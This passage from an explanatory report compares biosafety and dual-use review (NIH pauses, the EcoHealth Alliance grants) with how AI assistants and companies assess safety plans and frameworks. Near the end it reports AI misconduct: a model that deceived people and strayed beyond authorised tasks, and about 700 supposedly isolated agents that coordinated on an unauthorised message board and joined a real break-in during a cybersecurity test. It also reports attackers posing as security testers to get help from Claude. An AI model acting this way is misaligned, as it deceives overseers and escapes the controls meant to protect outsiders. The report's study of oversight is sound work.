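If only one level of review was right, at least 12 of the 43 sites (28%) chose the wrong one. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a board may choose a full review out of caution even when the rules allow a simpler one. But one site saw no need for review while another found the study too risky, and that gap is harder to excuse. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The research team spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on the approvals.

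Goldman and Katz (1982), in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, tested whether boards notice real problems by giving 22 boards at US medical centres three deliberately flawed research plans. The boards applied noticeably different standards, and some approved defective designs. This test comes closer to measuring error than the veterans' study does, because the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with each plan.

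These results transfer only partly to risky biology. Unlike biosafety committees, ethics boards spend much of their time on consent forms and privacy. Biosafety committees also share a standard scale of containment levels, which should make their decisions more consistent, though Undark reported that members of one New York committee debated whether a study belonged at Level 1 or Level 2. Dual-use decisions probably vary more than containment decisions, because reviewers have no common scale and have to guess what a stranger might do with the results.

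An AI assistant's consistency is easier to test than a committee's, because a committee would remember its earlier answers. An AI company can have a model judge the same proposal a hundred times without that memory and measure how often it contradicts itself. This wouldn't show how often the model is right, since it could give the same wrong answer every time.

### The pauses of 2014 and 2025

The best evidence on false positives comes from the two times the US government stopped a whole group of projects at once. In October 2014, after the bird flu dispute and several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 14 institutions a total of 18 letters identifying projects and contracts it believed the pause covered.

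When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had originally halted 21 projects. NIH had since made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some researchers had complained that the pause blocked attempts to adapt MERS to mice, which they needed to test drugs and vaccines.

NIH let 10 of the projects, nearly half, resume before the pause ended. This suggests that the original boundary covered a lot of work that officials wanted to continue. But the 10 can't all be counted as false positives, because the government allowed exceptions for urgent public health needs, and a project can be both urgent and dangerous.

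The second pause began with an executive order in May 2025 and was broader. By July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis alone. In a letter to the White House, NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. This time, NIH (2025) said it would not accept requests to exempt work it judged to meet the order's definition.

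Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In some, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium. The influenza team in the earlier example would have had the same problem, because an experiment on how resistance arises can look much like an attempt to create it.

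NIH experts had considered some of this work safe. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list. That would be roughly a quarter of the suspended awards.

NIH defended the decision in a statement that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. It said the staff's job had been to list every project that could meet the definition, but they had "inappropriately" decided which ones did. Memoli had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to come later under a new policy.

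On this account, NIH deliberately accepted false positives to miss fewer dangerous projects. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, but it narrowed the filter after two months. NIH's temporary pause, by contrast, was still in force in late July 2026, more than a year after it began.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations. It said the agency had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years, and that this had halted work on new drugs and diagnostic tests. It also warned that the suspensions could drive scientists out of the field. These organisations represent researchers and patients with a stake in the funding, and nobody has yet measured how long the pause will delay any treatment. The judgement of NIH's own reviewers is stronger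 evidence that the agency stopped safe work.

Someone can support stricter rules without supporting such a wide pause. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, while several other experts worried that its vague wording would block low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

The July 2026 policy has drawn the same criticism. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent or treat disease. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asks what specific gap another oversight committee would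 fill. One gap, according to the 2023 findings, was that agencies were deciding for themselves which projects to refer.

These critics predict false positives, but it is too early to count them. Much will depend on how reviewers apply a footnote in which the U.S. Government tells them to weigh a project's contribution to new medical treatments against its possible harm to society. Reviewers who read it generously could spare many of the tuberculosis studies, but if they read it strictly, the government might permanently refuse to fund some of the work it only paused in 2025.

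### Which mistakes each kind of rule produces

A list of dangerous agents mainly produces false negatives, because new threats aren't on it. Officials can add them, but that risks false positives. When COVID-19 appeared, the health department was reluctant to put the virus on its list of tightly controlled pathogens. Officials told GAO that listing it would have burdened the laboratories and hospitals testing and treating patients with extra inspections and reports. The law allowed exemptions during an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. A list's errors are at least predictable, since two reviewers using the same list will usually agree about what is on it.

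Reviewers who judge research by its possible outcomes can catch a threat that nobody has listed. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the July policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens toward the possible consequences of research. This approach is less consistent, because reviewers have to predict results and decide what to compare them with. They can be too lenient or too strict, depending on how they interpret the policy. Agencies may have referred too few projects when they decided for themselves what they could "reasonably" anticipate. NIH paused everything that might qualify, including studies that its own experts considered safe.

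If the definition covers safe research by mistake, a funding ban creates a false positive that a good safety plan can't fix. The ban also applies only to research the government funds. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A ban may push some dangerous work there, where fewer people will review it.

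Anthropic's restrictions on frontier AI work have the weaknesses of both a list and a funding ban. Like a list, they can flag the start-up in request A and miss the agent loop in request C. Like a funding ban, they bind only people who depend on one provider, so a developer whom Claude turns away can take the same request to another company's model.

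## How are reviewers misled?

Most of what a reviewer knows about a project comes from the person who wants to run it. If that person's description is wrong, even a careful committee can approve dangerous work. Some applicants lie and others sincerely misjudge their own research, but their applications can look identical. An AI assistant also relies on what the person asking for help tells it, and it has fewer ways to check.

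### How wrong descriptions get through

Applicants often decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Under the older US dual-use policy, as GAO explains, researchers had to identify their own potentially dangerous work before their institution assessed it. The July 2026 policy still starts with the researcher's answer, but adds signed attestations and random audits. Answering "no" may save a researcher months of review, which is a motive to answer wrongly. Researchers can also be wrong in good faith, since someone who has handled a virus safely for twenty years may struggle to see the next experiment as dangerous.

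A description can also be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, if the applicant has worded it to fall just outside the definition of work that needs review. P3CO review didn't cover surveillance of natural pathogens or work to develop and produce vaccines, so a project that counted as either didn't need it. Many projects do belong in these categories, and a reviewer can check by asking what will happen in the laboratory. Rewording the summary doesn't reduce the risk if the laboratory work stays the same. NIH funded one influenza proposal only after a revision changed the experiment itself, replacing methods that would have enhanced a pathogen.

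After approval, reviewers depend on the applicant's reports. When a report doesn't arrive, nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the work was uneventful or produced something alarming.

Researchers can also move work to a funder or country with weaker rules. This is often legal and may have nothing to do with avoiding review, for instance when the animals that carry a virus live abroad. It misleads reviewers when they can see only part of a project but believe they are overseeing all of it.

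### The EcoHealth Alliance grants

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people, is an unusually well-documented case. In 2014 NIH gave it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The disputed experiments with the WIV1 virus described earlier were part of this grant.

In May 2016, during the first pause on gain-of-function research, NIH's infectious disease institute asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered its work. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the health department's final decision in the case, EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It also offered to halt experiments with any hybrid that grew much faster than expected, tell the institute and help decide what to do next. The institute concluded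 that the pause did not apply and wrote the stop condition into the grant, setting the limit at a tenfold (one log) increase in growth over the parent strain.

The institute left the condition out of the 2017 renewal by mistake, then restored a weaker version in 2018. The new version compared a virus's growth with that of wild-type strains instead of the parent strain. If a virus passed the limit, EcoHealth still had to notify the institute immediately but no longer had to stop.

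EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH didn't receive it until 3 August 2021. NIH saw evidence in one of the reported experiments that a hybrid virus had passed the limit. NIH had no record of being notified immediately, and EcoHealth disputed nearly everything that followed.

| Question | EcoHealth's account | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
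| Why was the report late? | NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out | NIH's logs showed no lockout that prevented filing, and showed EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021 |
| Had NIH already heard about the experiment? | Yes, in the fourth-year report of April 2018 | NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments |
| Did the virus pass the limit? | No | NIH believed it did; the auditors did not judge the science |
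| Where were the original laboratory notebooks? | In Wuhan; EcoHealth had forwarded NIH's request | NIH never received them |

The lockout claim also conflicts with an October 2021 email from EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak. He wrote that EcoHealth had prepared the report but assumed that filing was no longer necessary after NIH renewed the grant. That would have been an ordinary mistake, but HHS faulted EcoHealth for still blaming a lockout in January 2025, after NIH had produced the logs.

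The notebooks could have shown whether there was one experiment or two. EcoHealth supported its account with an assurance from its collaborator in Wuhan, but NIH did not accept this as a substitute for the original data. EcoHealth's contract with the Wuhan institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. Without that clause, EcoHealth had little basis for demanding the records, though the clause might not have helped, since the institute stopped cooperating after the COVID-19 outbreak.

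#### What the inspector general found

*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) describes failings at both organisations, based on an audit of three grants worth about $8 million. EcoHealth filed its report late, failed for at least five years to disclose required details of the money it passed on, and claimed $89,171 in costs that the rules didn't allow. It told the auditors that it had repaid the $89,171.

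NIH should have asked about the missing report within 30 days of the deadline. It took almost two years, even though its online system had listed the report as a draft the whole time. In April 2020 NIH also terminated the grant without following the required procedures, then reinstated and immediately suspended it. These actions may have made communication harder, but the report was almost seven months late by then.

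The auditors agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it. One of the audit's 15 recommendations was that NIH define what it means by "immediate", and HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards* still listed it as open as of July 2026. The 24-hour deadline in the July 2026 policy removes this ambiguity for the most dangerous results.

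#### The penalty and the remaining disputes

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it in January 2025, which excludes it from federal grants and contracts until 14 May 2029. The five-year term exceeds the rules' normal maximum of three years. According to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025), Daszak also received five years. The Wuhan institute, which never contested its case, received a ten-year debarment in 2023.

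By the time of the decision, EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, rewritten its policies, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to give up research on recombinant viruses. The HHS official who decided the case wrote that the changes "came too late, so I do not believe in their authenticity". This is harsh, but the reasoning is sound within limits. An organisation facing the loss of its federal funding would promise reform whether or not it meant to change, so EcoHealth's promises revealed little about its intentions.

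People still disagree about whether the research was gain-of-function work. The House committee said in its release that it was, NIH concluded that it was not, and the auditors took no position. NIH told the auditors it did not believe that either of the disputed experiments was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19. The penalty was for missing reports, missing records and inaccurate claims, and HHS did not find that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic.

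### Was it deception?

HHS concluded that EcoHealth's conduct showed a lack of business honesty, but the same official had too little information to say how far EcoHealth had planned or initiated the wrongdoing. The question of intent remained partly open even though investigators had the system logs, years of letters, Daszak's testimony and reports from both parties in Congress. A committee reviewing an application form has much less evidence of intent.

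A reviewer usually does better to ask whether a statement can be checked than whether its author is lying. With a notebook, NIH would have been able to answer its question about the two experiments without having to judge Daszak's character.

The remedy still depends on intent. If researchers misclassify their work because a term is vague, a clearer definition or a second opinion should help. NIH's failure to define "immediate" was a problem of this kind. A clearer form won't stop someone who intends to deceive, and may show that person which answer to avoid. Catching deliberate deception takes evidence that the applicant doesn't control, such as NIH's login records.

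A funder's staff can also hide information. David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIH's infectious disease institute, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to conceal federal records, according to *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (Associated Press, 2026). The Justice Department alleges that the records included discussions of an effort to revive a coronavirus grant. This made the funder's decisions harder for outsiders to examine, though it is a different offence from misleading a safety review.

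### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows. No study gives a rate for deception in biosafety or dual-use review, or for honest misclassification.

The available counts don't measure how often reviewers are misled. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required* shows that NIH was missing around three-quarters of the audit reports that foreign grant recipients owed it, so it often lacked information it had asked for. But these were general grant audits with no special connection to biosafety, and the count covers missing reports, not false ones.

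No one can work out a rate from known cases either. Investigators went through EcoHealth's files because of a pandemic and a political fight over its origin. Most grants never get such scrutiny, so a similar lapse elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. The random audits in the July 2026 policy could provide a first estimate if the government publishes the results. For example, if auditors checked 200 "no" answers and found 4 wrong, the true share of wrong answers would probably be between about 0.5% and 5%. That estimate would still exclude any deception the auditors failed to detect.

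### What an assistant can't check

NIH knew who EcoHealth was, but an assistant usually can't check who is asking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as security testers to get help from Claude. Researchers have also tried to influence AI systems that review their papers.

In its August 2026 post on biology safeguards, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, so some of these actors may have plenty of money and expertise. The same post shows that suspicion alone is a poor guide, because an honest description of legitimate research can sound alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood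 pressure crash.

People can also tell an assistant something false that they believe is true, as when Irregular's testers told the model that it was offline. Checking the network might have prevented the break-in, but judging the testers' honesty would not have.

AI assistants can rely on reports even less than biology reviewers can. NIH could eventually notice that a report was two years late, but an assistant normally hears nothing more about a project once the conversation ends. It can't enforce a deadline or compare the results with the plan, so it has to get whatever assurance it needs before or during the work.

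### How much should a statement count?

Suppose an assistant asks whether a project has ethics approval. To weigh the user's answer, it divides the chance that an honest user would give that answer by the chance that a dishonest user would. It then multiplies its existing odds that the user is honest by this ratio to get the new odds.

If 90% of honest users and 80% of dishonest users say they have an approval, the weight is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, so the answer should barely change the assistant's estimate of whether the user is honest. If the assistant instead asks for an approval that it can check with the committee that issued it, and 60% of honest users and 3% of dishonest users could supply one, the weight is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

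In the earlier example, a flagged request had a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, so the odds were about 21 to 1 that it was harmless. The table shows how these weights change those odds, assuming for simplicity that dishonest users send all the dangerous requests and honest users send all the harmless ones.

| What the user does | Honest users | Dishonest users | Weight | Chance of danger afterwards |
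|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is an approval | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 4.1% |
| Doesn't say so | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 8.7% |
| Supplies a checkable approval | 60% | 3% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Doesn't supply one | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 10.3% |

Nearly all users claim an approval, so claiming one barely helps a user's case, while not claiming one roughly doubles the chance of danger.

Adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help much. It would take about 25 independent statements, each with a weight of 1.125, to match one checkable approval, and statements written by the same person aren't independent. Writing a convincing page about containment and monitoring also used to require some knowledge of the subject, but now a user can have a language model write it. If honest and dishonest users submit equally polished pages, the polish has a weight of 1.

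The approval's weight of 20 depends on someone checking it. If the assistant can only read an uploaded document, more dishonest users could pass off a false one. If 40% of dishonest users could do this, the weight would fall to 1.5. This is one argument for verified access, in which someone outside the conversation checks the approval.

Commitments are stronger evidence when they would burden a dishonest user more than an honest one, or when the user can't easily back out. EcoHealth's 2016 offer to stop if a virus grew too fast was weak evidence, because a careless organisation could have made it as easily as a careful one. A contract giving NIH direct access to the Wuhan notebooks, signed before the experiments began, would have been better, although the institute might still have broken it. For the hacking test in request D, a promise to keep the model away from outsiders is weak evidence.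 A closed network that the assistant can test for itself is much stronger, and it protects outsiders even if the user's motives are bad.

An important limit of the calculation is that honest users can run dangerous projects. A genuine approval makes it much more likely that the university group in request B is what it claims to be, but the committee may have judged the project badly or known little about AI.

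Even a strong check shouldn't be required of everyone. On these numbers, 40% of honest users have no approval to show, perhaps because they work alone or no committee reviews their kind of research. Nearly nine in ten flagged users who don't show approval are still harmless, so the assistant should look for other evidence before turning them away.

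## What does an adequate AI safety plan contain, and can a reviewer tell?

AI companies and regulators largely agree on what a safety plan should cover, so a reviewer can easily check a plan for missing parts. Judging from a document whether the plan would work is much harder. In 2026, outside experts who had seen some of Anthropic's confidential material agreed several times that the risk from its models was low, but found that the company's arguments didn't show this.

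### What most frameworks contain

Frontier safety frameworks are plans for whole companies, but a plan for a single project needs most of the same parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR has a stake in the subject because it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

A framework usually begins with threat models, which are plausible ways for an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. For each threat, the company sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI sets two, called "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI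 doesn't plan to release it.

Thresholds don't work if the tests underestimate what a model can do, so many companies promise to test for its full capabilities. When a model crosses a threshold, the company strengthens its protections against theft of the weights and restricts what users can do with the model. Most companies also set conditions for halting release or development if those protections aren't ready.

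The table gives METR's counts and applies each part to the hacking test in request D.

| Part of the framework | Frameworks with it | What it could mean in request D |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | The level of hacking skill at which the test needs stronger isolation |
| Tests of the model's full ability | 7 | Giving the model the tools and time a serious attacker would have |
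| Timing of tests | 9 | Testing again when the model or its tools change |
| Security for the weights | 11 | Keeping the unfiltered model where nobody can copy it |
| Limits on use | 12 | A closed network and a list of systems the model may attack |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | A result that would make the evaluator advise against release |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | An event that ends the test at once |
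| Accountability | 12 | A named person who watches the run and can stop it |
| Updates to the plan | 12 | A revision after every surprise |

In request D, two of these parts conflict. To learn a model's full ability, evaluators turn off its misuse filters and give it good tools, which makes it more dangerous during the test. Those filters are among the limits on use that every company describes, which are mostly meant to protect the public from a released model. The plan has to replace the filters with other protections, such as stronger isolation and live monitoring.

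### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached.

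That last requirement would also improve a small project's plan. Once a model has passed every threshold in a plan, the plan won't trigger any new safeguards as the model improves.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they must cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

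The fine gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can be caught breaking a promise to stop training when a model passes a certain test score, but it can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" stopping "as appropriate". An assistant reading a user's safety plan can check for this kind of vagueness by asking what the team would have to do, or fail to do, for an outsider to say that it had broken the plan.

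California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The California law may not last in its present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who complains that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable because a company can't foresee every situation when it writes a plan, but a stop condition that the company can remove when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders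 little assurance.

Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier example at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final version of the framework, from August 2025, left the thresholds out. Someone who read only that version wouldn't know they had existed, so it's worth asking for a plan's earlier versions too.

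### Safeguards for research done by AI agents

The four minimum safeguards that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025 fit request C better than either set of rules, because neither set was written for a small team running an agent loop. The safeguards came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government circles in several countries. The experts tied them to two thresholds.

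A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up its AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

Anthropic may already meet that definition. If AI speeds up its research by a factor of 1.9, as the November estimate mentioned earlier suggests, then removing the AI would cut the pace to 1/1.9 of its present level, a loss of about 47%. Laying off half the staff would cut the pace by 50% if output were proportional to headcount, and by less if computing power is the constraint. These losses are close enough that whether Anthropic meets the definition depends on how much each extra researcher adds.

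By the time a company reaches this first threshold, it should have two safeguards in place:

1. Its people thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and why they believe them to be safe, even when agents do most of the work.
2. It has tools to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved.

The second threshold is higher, and developers may never cross it. AI agents would have to be able to improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year. They would need little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train the leading models of the day. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Two more safeguards should be ready by then:

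3. The company rapidly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems it uses only internally.
4. Its security can stop insiders, well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software.

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools and don't intend them to trigger action automatically. They also warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for the first threshold before starting would be late.

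| Safeguard | For a small team | For a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the work | Feasible: a person explains each change before the loop adopts it | Harder, because agents make far more changes than staff can study |
| Detect misuse of computing power | Mostly feasible: a spending cap and a log of every job | Needs dedicated monitoring that agents can't switch off |
| Tell the government | Possible, but a small team may have no official contact | Feasible, and most useful here |
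| Stop well-funded thieves | Out of reach | Takes years of work |

The first safeguard may suit a small team better than a large company. Three people running 20 experiments a week can read all the code, while a company whose agents write most of its software can read only a sample. If the team in request C can't explain why its loop adopted last week's changes, the loop is already running faster than the team can follow.

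An assistant shouldn't object to every small team that lacks top-level security. A thief gains little from stealing a tiny model, and if the team uses a model hosted by another company, that company holds the weights. The lack of security becomes a serious objection when a small team holds weights that would be dangerous if stolen. Such a team probably shouldn't do the project on its own computers.

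### How the companies' plans scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally.

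Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best provision on each criterion from the other companies' frameworks.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
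| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy on how much risk is acceptable. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance because they rely on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Biology reviewers face the same difficulty with the terms "non-trivial" and "substantial" in the July 2026 policy.

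Companies test for the threats on their lists, but none scored above 10% for committing to look for other kinds of risk. Plans for preventing loss of control were also weak, and often described research the company hoped to do. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

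Within governance, companies did best on the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where nine scored at least 50%. So most companies say how they will decide, but few say how much risk would stop them from going ahead.

METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, while the median governance score from Stelling and colleagues was 20%. The two findings are compatible because METR checked whether a subject appeared, while Stelling and colleagues scored how firmly and fully the company dealt with it. Their scores don't measure whether a commitment is adequate. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

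A more basic objection is that a document may not match what the company does. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company may publish little and that a careless one may ignore the good plan it published. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers reply that companies ought to publish their commitments, so a low score still identifies a failing. This is a fair defence of scoring a company's public accountability, but the scores still aren't estimates of how safe each company is.

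The rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. For their frameworks alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

For an assistant, the biggest problem with such a scorecard is that it averages scores. Suppose the evaluator in request D submits a plan that is scored on ten equally weighted criteria and earns 90% on nine of them but 0% on network isolation. The average is 81%, far above any company's score, yet the model can still attack strangers. Some parts of a plan must therefore be requirements that high scores elsewhere can't offset. Which parts these are depends on the project. The hacking test needs network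 isolation, and the agent loop needs human approval.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably one of the most detailed safety arguments any AI company has made public. Anthropic made eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models was low, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

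Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

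The reason for a "low" verdict matters as much as the verdict. An argument based on limited capability no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, while one based on good monitoring might still apply. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after METR published this review. A reviewer who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss METR's reasons, which are the most useful part of the review for the next decision.

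METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful assistant would probably have rated the monitoring too highly if it had read only the public report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions.

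METR had reached similar verdicts earlier in the year. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the fact that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it isn't available to someone deciding whether a project should start.

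In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

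METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Most reviewers of a safety plan, and nearly all AI assistants, have no independent tests to rely on.

By November, the conclusion was less secure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR had much better access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible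 interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

These reviews suggest that a reviewer can more easily find flaws in a plan by reading documents than confirm that the plan is good. METR could find the miscounted answer and the missing scenario by reading closely, but it couldn't confirm that way that the monitoring worked, and the additional examples it saw counted against the monitoring. An assistant can likewise reject a plan with some confidence if the plan never mentions the open network. If the plan describes a closed network, the assistant learns only what the team intends to do or wants it to believe.

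Sometimes even the company doesn't know how far its practice has drifted from its plan. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in that report that a classifier had an eleven-month gap the company hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who asked Anthropic during those months whether the classifier was working could have received a sincere but wrong answer.

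In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are in too much of a hurry to verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence themselves and see which evaluators do good work.

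Small projects can supply concrete evidence too. Without writing anything extra, the university group in request B could show an assistant its training script, the size of its deceptive model and the settings that control who can download the model.

### When plans meet events

A plan is more credible if the company behind it has already given something up to follow it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

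This is better evidence about OpenAI's conduct than the 33% score for its framework. OpenAI ran tests that a model could fail, a model failed one, and the company halted a release. This doesn't prove that the whole system works. Outsiders don't know whether the result crossed a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand or managers decided on the day, and they can't count the models that passed but should have failed. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

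Two months earlier, a safety test had itself caused the damage, when the July break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the later discovery that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

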